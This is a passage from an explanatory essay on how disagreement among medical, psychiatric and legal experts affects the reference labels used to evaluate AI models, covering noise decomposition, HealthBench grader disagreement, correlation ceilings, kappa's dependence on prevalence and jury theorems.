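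The researchers also tried pooling the grades. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants classified 25.4 percent of the patients in Bern correctly. The researchers measured how learnable each consultant's grades were by training a model on some of them and testing how often it predicted the rest, which ranged from 50 to 77 percent of the time. A model trained on the majority vote of only the consultants above 70 percent classified 43.8 percent of the Bern patients correctly.

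The improvement is large, but a model can learn an expert's grades easily if they are consistent, even if they are wrong. It could perfectly predict the grades of a consultant who gave every patient a C. The better of the two models also did worse than a rule that calls every patient ready to leave, which would have been right half the time, though the scoring counted every B, C or D as an error and so favored models that often used the extreme grades. The result is a good reason to check experts for consistency before pooling their answers, but it doesn't show which experts were right.

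### Noise, and what only looks like noise

Sylolypavan and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to differences in judgment, bias and noise, since the consultants were experienced and understood the task. They define noise as unwanted variation among judgments that should ideally be identical, a definition taken from the 2021 book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The book describes three kinds of noise.

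Level noise is a difference in overall severity, as when one doctor grades every patient half a grade sicker than a colleague does. Pattern noise is a difference that depends on the case. A doctor might be stricter than a colleague about elderly patients and more lenient about young ones, so that their averages match while they disagree about almost everyone. Occasion noise is variation within one person, who grades a record B on Monday and C on Friday. A single score can then be written as

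score = overall average + case + level + pattern + occasion.

Ideally, scores would differ only because the cases differ. If the terms are independent, their variances add, so a researcher can estimate each one's share of the total. Separating pattern noise from occasion noise requires the same person to judge the same case twice, which none of the three studies did. In a 2017 study of breast biopsies, pathologists looked again at slides they had already diagnosed. For atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. Some of the apparent disagreement between specialists therefore comes from individual specialists being inconsistent.

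The three kinds of noise describe where judgments vary, but not why. Suppose a doctor consistently grades patients as sicker than her colleagues do. She might do this out of habit, or because she assumes the worst when the record leaves out something important. She might think that grade D starts at a lower dose of noradrenaline. Or she might err on the side of caution because she believes that sending a dying patient to an ordinary ward is much worse than keeping a healthy one. All four count as level noise in the statistics, but only habit is noise in the everyday sense. The others are missing information, a different standard and different values.

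### What 186 physicians disputed

HealthBench is a dataset that OpenAI built to test how well AI models handle health questions. Physicians gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a model's response met each of a set of written criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases, each a response paired with one criterion. Exactly two physicians graded 94 percent of the cases, and graders disagreed in 22.5 percent of all cases.

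Physicians agreed on 77.5 percent of cases, but they answered "met" 77 percent of the time, and two people who did so at random would agree on about 65 percent. That implies a kappa of about 0.36, roughly the same as in Glasgow. HealthBench reports agreement of 55 to 75 percent, both between physicians and between physicians and a model. This range is lower than 77.5 percent probably because it comes from a score that gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the common ones. HealthBench calls the disagreement "inherent in the exercise".

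To find the source of the disagreement, Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance of the verdicts into parts due to the physician and the criterion, and a residual. The physician accounted for 2.4 percent, meaning that most physicians were about equally lenient. The criterion accounted for 15.8 percent, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The other 81.8 percent was residual. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

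They interpret the residual as a mixture of pattern and occasion noise, which overstates the noise. Their calculation has no separate term for the case, so the residual also contains real differences between good and bad responses, including those that both graders recognized. The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the variance comes from disagreement between graders. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, two verdicts have a variance of one half when they differ and zero when they match. Disagreement in 22.5 percent of cases therefore contributes about 0.11 to a total variance of 0.18, or about 62 percent. The remaining 38 percent comes from differences among criteria and among responses, which the graders were meant to detect.

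Disagreement is still the largest part, and Borgohain and Mariathas could predict little of it. Medical specialty made almost no difference. Criteria with more value-laden wording drew more disagreement, but wording and length together explained only about 1 percent of the variation. Physicians agreed about responses that were clearly good or bad and disagreed about borderline ones, but this is partly because the measure of quality came from the same verdicts.

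Missing information was a better predictor. In a separate exercise covering 8,526 cases, groups of physicians had tagged some of the health questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when the question left out relevant information, while real medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. Physicians can agree that medicine has no firm answer to a question, and also agree on whether a response admitted it. But if the question leaves out the patient's age, for example, each physician has to guess what a good response would have assumed, and their guesses may differ.

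The comparison wasn't an experiment, however, and questions with missing details may also have had different criteria. The group of criteria about seeking more context had the highest rate of disagreement in the dataset, 30 percent. Some of the effect may come from how hard it is to judge whether a response asked for enough.

### Three psychiatrists

In mental health, where biological tests cannot settle most disputes, experts' individual outlooks seem to matter more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four AI models to invented messages about mental-health problems. The psychiatrists did not know which model had written each response. They rated eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm, on five-point scales with a written description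 for each point. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales together and discussing practice ratings.

The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on everything they rated. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a response stated the AI's limits, to 0.295, for active listening. Averaging the three ratings raised the ICC to between 0.223 and 0.556, so even the averages depended heavily on which three psychiatrists the researchers had recruited.

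The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study seem to have disagreed about everything, and somewhat more about the gravest cases. Ratings deviated from their average by 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the lowest of all. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), but it is small, at about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues state in their abstract that disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm, but it was slightly higher for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, at 0.602.

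The "boundaries" scale, which covers the AI's limits, shows how such a disagreement can arise. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. Rater A gave only 3s, 4s and 5s, averaging 3.8. In interviews afterward, C reported giving a high score only when the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that a response didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both followed the instructions, which allowed either reading.

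Jafari and colleagues attribute the differences between raters to three outlooks. Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, since a response can be safe but so cold that the user closes the chat. Rater C stressed culture and circumstances, and held that an AI that knows nothing about a user's life should be very open about its limits. They conclude that the disagreement is principled and that averaging the three raters' scores gives a result that represents nobody's clinical judgment.

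The interviews make this convincing for boundaries, but some of the statistics behind the broader claim are weaker than they look. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the researchers take to mean that when one rater scored high, the others tended to score low. But a steady gap between two raters can produce a negative value by itself, as with the two physicians in the earlier example, whose scores always differed by one point. The researchers also note that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96 percent of cases. However, C gave a 2 in 92 percent of all cases, so A's score made hardly any difference to C's.

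The article is also inconsistent about its harm scales. In the methods section, 5 is the best score on every scale, but in the results section a higher score means more harm. C's average on the two harm scales was about 4.75, so C saw either the most danger in the responses or the least. The argument that C had one coherent outlook, in which AI responses are both inadequate and dangerous, holds only if a higher score means more harm.

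### Does it matter who the expert is?

The individual physician accounted for 2.4 percent of the variance in HealthBench, whereas in the other study Rater A's average was half a point higher than Rater C's overall and 1.7 points higher on boundaries. Several differences between the studies probably contribute to this contrast.

Most obviously, the number of experts matters. One unusual rater can dominate the results in a group of three but has little effect in a group of 186. Jafari and colleagues call their study an existence proof, and three people are enough to show that psychiatrists can differ in this way, but not how common it is. All three trained in the United States, so a group trained in more countries might differ more.

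The answer format also affects how much disagreement shows up. Two physicians who would rate a response 3 and 5 out of 5 may both answer "met" to a yes-or-no question, which hides the difference in their severity. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares two formats within one group of experts, who assessed research papers on whether microbes cause cancer. Every expert gave a different answer 7.7 percent of the time on multiple-choice questions and 19.8 percent of the time on rating scales, where the ratings usually fell on three neighboring points. Format can't explain the whole gap, because the two sets of questions covered different things, and the rating scales were used for broad matters such as how reliable a paper was.

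HealthBench also gave its graders a narrower task. They checked one criterion at a time, and whoever wrote the criterion had already decided what a good response should contain. The psychiatrists had to decide for themselves what counted as empathy or a proper boundary. If people disagreed over values while drafting HealthBench's criteria, that disagreement would not show in the graders' verdicts.

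The figure of 2.4 percent covers only how lenient each physician was overall. A physician who is strict about referrals to the emergency room and relaxed about tone could still have an average pass rate. Borgohain and Mariathas note among their study's limitations that they also tried letting each physician's severity vary by criterion. This variation accounted for about half of the variance they had assigned to the criteria, or roughly 8 percent of the total. That is about three times the effect of overall leniency, and it is the same kind of difference as Rater C's strictness about boundaries. So the two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Raters' standards differ in both, and in HealthBench they differ mostly on particular criteria.

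Results from records of routine care differ again, mainly because the measure is so different. Janczewski, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-clinician diagnostic agreement of shock etiology*, examined the notes of clinicians treating 7,302 intensive-care patients in shock, a dangerous failure of the circulation. Software extracted the causes each clinician had written down, such as infection or heart failure. For 18.2 percent of patients, there was no day in the first few when all the notes named the same causes. This is a lenient test, since one day of agreement was enough to pass and clinicians on the same ward can read each other's notes.

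The patients whose doctors never fully agreed were more often severely ill from the start, and 41.5 percent of them died in the hospital, compared with 27.6 percent of the rest. Disagreement may have delayed the right treatment, or the hardest cases may have led to both more disagreement and more deaths. Either way, experts seem to agree least about some of the patients for whom a hospital would most want a reliable check on a model.

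### Disagreement about the features themselves

All of these figures concern experts' verdicts on how ill a patient is, whether a response is good, or what caused the shock. Comparing a model's feature ranking with an expert's requires knowing how far experts agree about the features, which very few studies have measured. The Glasgow study measured this only indirectly, through models. Liu and colleagues averaged their pediatricians' scores. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User* (2023) did the same with three fraud analysts, who scored the features of credit-card-style transactions from 0 to 4 for a test of explanation methods.

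The clearest measurement of expert disagreement comes from law. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave two specialists in human-rights law the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the human-rights convention that a state was accused of violating, the lawyers predicted the outcome and highlighted the words they thought made that outcome more likely. Across 76 case-article pairs, their agreement on which words to highlight, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56.

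Counting single words is a strict test of agreement, because two lawyers can pick out the same event but highlight different amounts of the passage about it. One highlighted 485 words per pair on average, and the other 373. Even so, two specialists with the same text and instructions differed widely on which parts mattered, with a kappa of only 0.24 between them. The models that Xu and colleagues tested did worse, with a kappa of about 0.1 against either lawyer.

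The causes resembled those in HealthBench. The lawyers knew which articles were at issue but not which complaints were the main ones. Kappa was 0.086 on the secondary complaints that the court's database tends to omit, compared with 0.278 on the rest. The lawyers also agreed less about the right to a fair trial, which has many parts, because nobody had told them which one the applicant had invoked. Legal uncertainty did not lower agreement, which was slightly higher on cases that had divided the judges (0.344 against 0.218), perhaps because the law had settled by the time the lawyers read those cases.

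The nearest equivalent in medicine is a small study in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026), in which 20 people recruited as expert informants judged which of eight variables in a simplified model of lung disease influence one another. Some were almost always highly confident, while others' confidence varied widely from question to question. This suggests another reason for caution about averaged importance scores, which can depend heavily on whoever gives extreme ratings most often.

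*Can Causality Cure Confusion Caused By Correlation (in Software Analytics)?* (Rayegan and Menzies, 2026) describes a plan for a more direct study in software engineering. For each dataset, 15 to 20 experts will rate each feature as having no impact, a mild impact or a certain impact on a goal such as a server's speed. The researchers will measure disagreement by the variance of the ratings and by Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each answer. Gini impurity is 0 if all the experts give the same answer and 0.67 if they split evenly among the three. The researchers will then train 20 decision trees on the same data and calculate how much the trees disagree, so that people and models can be compared on one scale.

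This study would be close to ideal for the question, but no results appear to have come out by early December 2026. Recruitment may be difficult. Rayegan and Menzies plan to send 300 to 500 invitations and expect 2 to 5 percent to be answered, which would give them 6 to 25 experts for four datasets. They will drop any dataset with fewer than ten complete responses.

### What a better question can fix

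Missing information is the easiest source of disagreement to reduce. If better questions had lowered the dispute rate for HealthBench's incomplete questions to the 13.2 percent seen where nothing was uncertain, the rate across the tagged set would have dropped from about 19 to 13 percent. That is nearly a third fewer disputes, so the effect looks more useful than it does in Borgohain and Mariathas's summary, where missing information explains only about 3 percent of the variation. This estimate is a best case because it assumes that the missing details caused all of the difference.

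Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement may also be of this kind. Rater B said that the same response could suit one patient and harm another, and that each rater had to imagine who was receiving it. A short description of the user might have brought the ratings closer together without changing anyone's outlook. When comparing feature rankings, the equivalent is to tell experts exactly what the model predicts, for which patients, and at what point in their care. The pediatricians in the pneumonia study may have ranked the features by how much danger they indicate, while the model predicted transfers.

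Better questions also reduce disagreement that comes from differing standards, but slowly. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), four legal experts wrote guidelines for judging whether a set of passages supports a court's finding. They labeled three decisions separately, met to argue over the differences, revised the guidelines, and repeated the process with four, two and three more decisions. They needed four rounds and twelve decisions, largely to settle what "supports" means. One expert then did the final evaluation alone, so there is no figure for how well the guidelines worked.

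Experts can also differ over how much a good answer should include. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians in China wrote answers to 285 medical cases, and other physicians graded them against 30 criteria per case. The answers met about 10 of the 30 on average. This may be more because busy doctors write briefly than because the two groups disagreed about medicine, but one group's answers would still have failed against an answer key made from the other group's criteria.

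The psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries is partly about which standard to apply and partly about values, and a better question could separate the two. A and C would surely have agreed on whether a response states that it comes from an AI, since that is a matter of fact, but rewording the question can't remove their disagreement over whether it should, which is a matter of values. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view and there may be no right answer to discover. Rater B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." A 90-minute session is weak evidence that longer training would fail, and the lawyers did make some progress over four rounds. But if a panel agrees only because its members have adopted a common rule, their agreement shows that they can follow the rule and gives no further reason to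 think it is right.

Feature rankings can hide value judgments in the same way. A doctor who most fears missing a fatal infection will rank immunodeficiency high, even if it rarely changes the outcome, while one who wants to keep beds free may rank it lower. If doctors were asked separately how often a feature changes the outcome and how bad it would be to overlook it, their answers would show which of the two they disagree about.

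Clearer questions probably help least with occasion noise, because a doctor can answer the same clear question differently on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20 to 40 percent of their residual, a guess they base on the pathologists who reread their own slides. Researchers could easily measure it by showing experts some cases twice and comparing each expert's two answers.

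## How does disagreement among experts distort a model's score?

If experts give different answers about the same case, no model can match all of them. Even a model that is always right loses points when the expert it is compared with makes a mistake. If those mistakes are random, researchers can calculate how many points the model loses. But if the model has learned to make the same mistakes as the expert, those mistakes raise its score.

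### How far noise lowers a correlation

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how random error weakens a correlation. For a model and an expert who score the same items, his formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(expert's reliability × model's reliability).

The true correlation is the correlation the two sets of scores would have if neither contained random error. Reliability here is the quantity that the ICC estimates. A finished model normally gives the same input the same score every time, so its reliability is 1 and only the expert's reliability lowers the correlation. Suppose the expert's reliability is 0.30, about the highest for any single psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study. A perfect model has a true correlation of 1, so its expected correlation with this expert is √0.30, or about 0.55.

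The scores of two such experts would correlate at only 0.30, because both sets contain noise. The perfect model adds no noise, so its scores would correlate more strongly with either expert's.

Testing more cases doesn't raise this ceiling, as *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an early textbook, points out. It only measures the 0.55 more precisely. Getting more experts to score each case does raise it, because independent errors partly cancel when researchers average them. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n experts, each with reliability r:

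reliability of the average = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With three experts, this is 0.90/1.60, or 0.56, and the ceiling is the square root of that.

| Experts averaged | Reliability of the average | Ceiling for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

*SCRIBE* (2026) collected people's ratings of meaning and checked such ceilings by correlating the average ratings of two groups of four raters. The two methods agreed to within 0.005.

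The table assumes that the experts' errors are independent, so one expert scoring a case too high doesn't make another more or less likely to do so. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. Such a bias also makes the experts look more reliable than they are, so the calculated ceiling is too high for a model that tracks the truth. Splitting the experts into two groups can't reveal the problem, because both groups have the same bias. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) extends the calculation to datasets where some items have more raters or more disagreement than others. It defines the perfect model as the one that best predicts the raters' average, so that model repeats any mistake the raters share.

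For feature rankings, the model's own reliability may be below 1, since retraining can change the order. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained ten versions of each network that judged how authentic images looked, and used the average correlation between versions as the model's reliability. If that reliability were 0.80, the ceiling against our single expert would drop from 0.55 to √(0.30 × 0.80), or 0.49.

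### What a low score can mean

Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling, the highest correlation that noise in the ratings allows. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tests a program that estimates how safe people would feel on a street in a photograph. The program's correlation with the average human rating was only 0.262. The ceiling was 0.737, so the corrected correlation is 0.355, and noise in the ratings explains only a little of the poor result. If each photograph had received only one rating, the ceiling would have been about 0.37 and the same program would have scored about 0.13.

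Noise can also make a model look worse on some cases than on others. Cumlin examined a program that predicts how people rate the quality of speech recordings. Its predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.87 overall, against a ceiling of 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.39, but the ceiling was also lower, at 0.70. The program was worse on these recordings, though by less than the drop from 0.87 to 0.39 suggests. On clean recordings, the correlation was 0.62 and the ceiling was 0.82. Clean recordings probably differ less in quality, so there is less real variation for the raters or the program to detect.

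The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimate it uses, and a study with one expert has no such estimate. The kidney-transplant model's ranking correlated with one clinician's at 0.62 for graft loss and 0.42 for death. If the clinician's reliability was 0.60, the corrected figures are about 0.80 and 0.54. If it was 0.30, they are 1.13 and 0.77. These figures are approximate because Spearman derived the formula for ordinary correlations, not ranks. No correlation can exceed 1, and Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting such a result as 1.0, but it would be more informative to ask why it exceeds 1. The reliability estimate may be too low, the observed correlation may be high by chance, or the model and the clinician may share errors.

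Even with many raters, the ceiling can be very uncertain. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares AI programs' ratings with workers' ratings across occupations. The workers' average ratings had a reliability of 0.093 in the 237 occupations where the researchers could estimate it. That puts the ceiling at about 0.30, but the uncertainty in the estimate allows for anything from 0.14 to 0.40. When the researchers grouped the occupations into broad families, reliability rose to 0.731 and the ceiling to about 0.85. The paper treats the 0.30 as context that depends on assumptions, which seems right.

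### How a copy can beat a perfect model

So far, noise has lowered every model's score in the same proportion, so their ranking has not changed. The ranking can change when some models repeat the expert's mistakes more often than others. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions and is right 85 percent of the time.

| Model | True accuracy | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 85% |
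| As accurate as the expert, with independent errors | 85% | 74.5% |
| Exact copy of the expert | 85% | 100% |
| Repeats every error of the expert and adds its own | 70% | 85% |

Suppose an expert answers 85 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and models are scored by how often they agree with the expert. A perfect model scores 85 percent. A second model is as accurate as the expert but makes its errors independently. It agrees with the expert when both are right (0.85 × 0.85) and when both are wrong (0.15 × 0.15), so it scores 74.5 percent. A model that copies the expert is no more accurate than the second model, but it scores 100 percent, which is 25.5 points higher than the second model and 15 points higher than the perfect one. A model that makes all the expert's errors and also gets another 15 questions in 100 wrong scores 85 percent, the same as the perfect model.

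A model's agreement with an expert differs from its accuracy only on the questions that the expert gets wrong. On those questions, the model loses a point for answering correctly and gains one for repeating the expert's error. On yes-or-no questions, the model's accuracy can therefore be higher or lower than its agreement by as much as the expert's error rate. If the expert is wrong 15 percent of the time, a model that agrees with the expert 85 percent of the time could have any accuracy from 70 to 100 percent.

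*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives a condition under which agreement never overstates accuracy: when the reference answer is wrong, the model must be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. A model that copies the expert fails this condition completely, and one trained on the expert's answers may fail it in part. But a trained model can learn the expert's general rule without the day-to-day inconsistency. The paper cites a 1970 study in which models trained to mimic experts outperformed them.

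They also prove that experts' average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement, provided that one expert being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. If experts agree 74.5 percent of the time, their average accuracy is at most about 86 percent. They propose calling a model superhuman if its agreement with the experts' pooled answers exceeds that limit. If the reference were one expert's answers instead, a model that copied that expert exactly would score 100 percent and pass without being any better than the expert. Pooling helps if the experts make different mistakes, but a model that has learned the mistakes left in the pooled answers can still pass when it shouldn't.

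### Agreeing with experts as well as they agree with each other

Because experts disagree, researchers often compare a model's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) used a language model to label the steps in 626 records of AI agents at work, and three experts reviewed 25 of the records. The experts agreed with one another on 92.6 percent of labels and with the language model on 95.7 percent. The paper concludes that the automated labeling operates "within the range of human expert judgment".

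If everyone's errors were independent, the model's agreement with experts would be good evidence that it is correct. On yes-or-no labels, experts who agree with each other 92.6 percent of the time would each be right about 96 percent of the time, and a model that agrees with them 95.7 percent of the time would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

But some questions mislead many people in the same way. Suppose every expert answers 80 easy questions out of 100 correctly, but has a 70 percent chance of making the same mistake on each of the 20 hard ones. The experts are right 86 percent of the time on average. Two of them agree on all 80 easy questions and on an average of 11.6 hard ones, or 91.6 percent overall. Now take a model that makes the common mistake on all 20 hard questions. It agrees with a typical expert on 14 of them, more than two experts agree on, because it always gives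 the popular wrong answer while the experts give it only some of the time. The model can then get an average of 2.4 easy questions wrong and still match the experts' 91.6 percent agreement, even though its accuracy is 77.6 percent, more than eight points below theirs.

Human agreement can also be too easy a standard. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses data in which 80 trained raters scored how fluently people spoke a second language. A single rater's scores correlated with the consensus at about 0.6, but the consensus was so reliable that a perfect model could have reached 0.99. A program that matched a typical rater would still be far below that limit. A model may also agree with each expert better than the experts agree with each other, as in the five-feature example, simply because it falls between them.

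### How the choice of expert changes the verdict

Many doctors now use software that records and transcribes their consultations. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking these transcripts against clinical guidelines to find lapses in care. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the idea, led by Misrai, on 124 urology consultations. An AI auditor flagged possible problems, and three academic urologists judged which flags were meaningful. The urologists had the same transcripts and guidelines, but their agreement was only "slight to fair", which conventionally means a kappa of no more than about 0.4. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgments served as the reference.

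Differences between experts can be large. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (Çetin and Danış, 2026), three emergency physicians used the same checklist to review the same 117 patients for urinary catheters placed without a valid reason. One physician found 1 such patient (0.9 percent), the most senior found 10 (8.5 percent), and the third found 30 (25.6 percent). The senior physician's 10 included the first physician's 1, and the third physician's 30 included all of the senior physician's 10.

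No AI took part in the study, but suppose an AI auditor had flagged exactly the 10 patients whose catheters the senior physician judged inappropriate. It would score perfectly by the senior physician's standard. By the strictest standard for calling a catheter inappropriate, 9 of its 10 flags would be false alarms. By the loosest, all 10 flags would be correct, but the auditor would have missed 20 of the 30 inappropriate catheters. Çetin and Danış did not treat the senior physician's answers as the truth, so we cannot tell from the study which of these scores would be right.

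Much of the gap came from one item on the checklist, neurogenic bladder, a loss of normal bladder function caused by nerve damage. The form gave stroke as an example of a cause. The senior physician ticked this item for 6 patients and another physician for none, but the physician who found only one inappropriate catheter ticked it for 44, apparently counting a stroke as enough. When Çetin and Danış replaced that physician's answers on this item with the senior physician's, the lowest rate rose from 0.9 to 4.3 percent.

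When experts disagree, a model's score can depend on how their answers are combined. Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2013), in *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation*, had people mark objects in ordinary photographs, fissures and landslides in images taken from above, and blood vessels in medical images. They scored detection programs against several combinations of these markings, and the programs' ranking depended heavily on how the markings were combined. Majority voting made the programs look better than they were, because it favored the more obvious features.

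A majority label can also hide how close the vote was. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored three radiologists and several AI models against the majority label of five other radiologists on 500 chest X-rays. Google's Gemini 3 had the following results on whether an X-ray showed a medical device, such as a tube.

| Vote among the five radiologists | X-rays | Accuracy of the other radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 |
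|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |

The radiologists were 26 points ahead of the model on the unanimous votes but only 5 points ahead on the closest ones. If radiologists are split 60 to 40 on an X-ray, another radiologist can be expected to side with the majority only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss, so skill can make little difference to the score. Across the conditions in the study, the older Gemini 2.5 even looked slightly better than Gemini 3 on the closest votes, although it was worse on the unanimous ones.

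Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement and relying more on the cases where experts agree. This makes it easier to tell a weak model from a strong one, but it also favors easy cases. Good results on X-rays that radiologists all read the same way don't show that a model can help with the ones they disagree on. Radiologists can also be wrong when they all agree.

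### Why kappa depends on how common each category is

In the catheter audit, one physician found only one inappropriate catheter, so a program that never flagged anyone would have agreed with that physician on 99.1 percent of patients. Kappa corrects for this kind of easy agreement, but the correction makes its value depend on how common each category is.

Abou Mrad and colleagues illustrate the problem with 100 AI-written medical notes that clinicians have marked safe or unsafe. The table extends their example to two programs that check the notes. In every row, Program A catches 90 percent of the unsafe notes and passes 90 percent of the safe ones, while Program B misses five unsafe notes and flags five safe ones. Both programs therefore agree with the clinicians on 90 percent of the notes.

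| Unsafe notes per 100 | Kappa for A | Kappa for B | Unsafe notes that B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 45 of 50 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 15 of 20 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 5 of 10 |
| 5 | 0.43 | −0.05 | 0 of 5 |

Program A is equally good at recognizing safe and unsafe notes in every row, yet its kappa falls by almost half. When nearly all the notes are safe, the agreement expected by chance rises from 50 to 82 percent, so each error lowers kappa more. Program B does get worse at catching unsafe notes, which lowers its kappa but doesn't show in its 90 percent agreement. Kappa alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, though. A has a kappa of 0.43 when 5 percent of notes are unsafe, and B has a kappa of 0.44 when 10 percent are, although A catches nine in ten unsafe notes and B only half.

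Kappas from two hospitals may therefore differ because their patients differ. The choice of test cases matters for the same reason. If researchers test program A on a sample in which half the notes are unsafe, they will report a kappa of 0.80, but a clinic where 5 percent are unsafe should expect 0.43. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), on matching patients to clinical trials, corrects for this. A clinician reviewed a sample that overrepresented some kinds of case, and the researchers then weighted each case to estimate kappa for the full collection.

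Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, a statistic whose estimate of chance agreement stays low when one category is rare. But AC1 can be too high. It is 0.89 for program B in the last row, even though B catches no unsafe notes. In the catheter audit, the physician who found one inappropriate catheter and the senior physician who found ten had an AC1 of 0.92 but a kappa of 0.17. Çetin and Danış recommend reporting both statistics. The counts are more informative than either, since they show that the two physicians agreed about only one of the ten.

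### What a study has to report

To interpret a model's score, a reader needs to know how well the experts agreed on the same cases and question. Abou Mrad and colleagues call this a matched baseline. To measure it, several clinicians apply the same written criteria without seeing the AI's answers or each other's. The study should report how many experts judged each case, how it combined their answers, and how the model scored against each expert. If another defensible reference standard would reverse the conclusion, the study should say so.

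For yes-or-no judgments, the study should include a table counting the cases where both the model and the experts said yes, both said no, only the model said yes, and only the experts said yes. It should also explain how the researchers chose the cases, and report results separately for cases that divided the experts and cases that didn't. For correlations, it should report both the uncorrected and corrected figures, with a range for the estimated ceiling. Because a model that copies the experts can outscore one that is always correct, readers also need to know who labeled the training data, and whether the same people or others trained in the same way supplied the reference answers.

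Liu and colleagues could have provided much of this for their pneumonia model with little extra work, because they already had separate scores from three pediatricians. They could have used those scores to estimate reliability and a ceiling, and to correlate SHAP's ranking with each doctor's. The estimates would still have been rough. Cumlin suggests using at least 50 items with three ratings each. When comparing feature rankings, the items are the features, and the pneumonia model had at most 41.

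## When is agreement among experts evidence that they are right?

A panel of experts seems to be a safer reference standard than a single expert, especially if its members agree. The oldest mathematical argument for trusting a panel is a theorem about majority votes between two options, which the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem assumes the voters are competent and independent.

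In the simplest version, competence means that every member has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is above one half. Independence means that once you know the right answer, one member's vote gives no further clue to how the others voted. If both assumptions hold and the number of members is odd, which prevents ties, larger groups are more likely to be right. As the group grows, the probability that it is right approaches 1, or 0 if each member is right less than half the time.

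### What shared errors do to a majority

A majority of three experts is right if all three are right or exactly two are. If each is right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For experts who are right 85 percent of the time, this is 0.614 + 0.325, or 93.9 percent.

Now suppose that 10 percent of cases mislead every expert, perhaps because one disease looks exactly like another on the only scan available. Each expert is still right 85 percent of the time overall, so each must be right in 94.4 percent of the other cases (0.85/0.90). The majority is right in 99.1 percent of those other cases, or 89.2 percent of all cases. Adding experts barely helps, because the majority will still be wrong in the 10 percent of cases that mislead everyone.

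| Experts on the panel | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, all wrong together on 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 89.9% |
| 11 | 99.7% | just under 90% |

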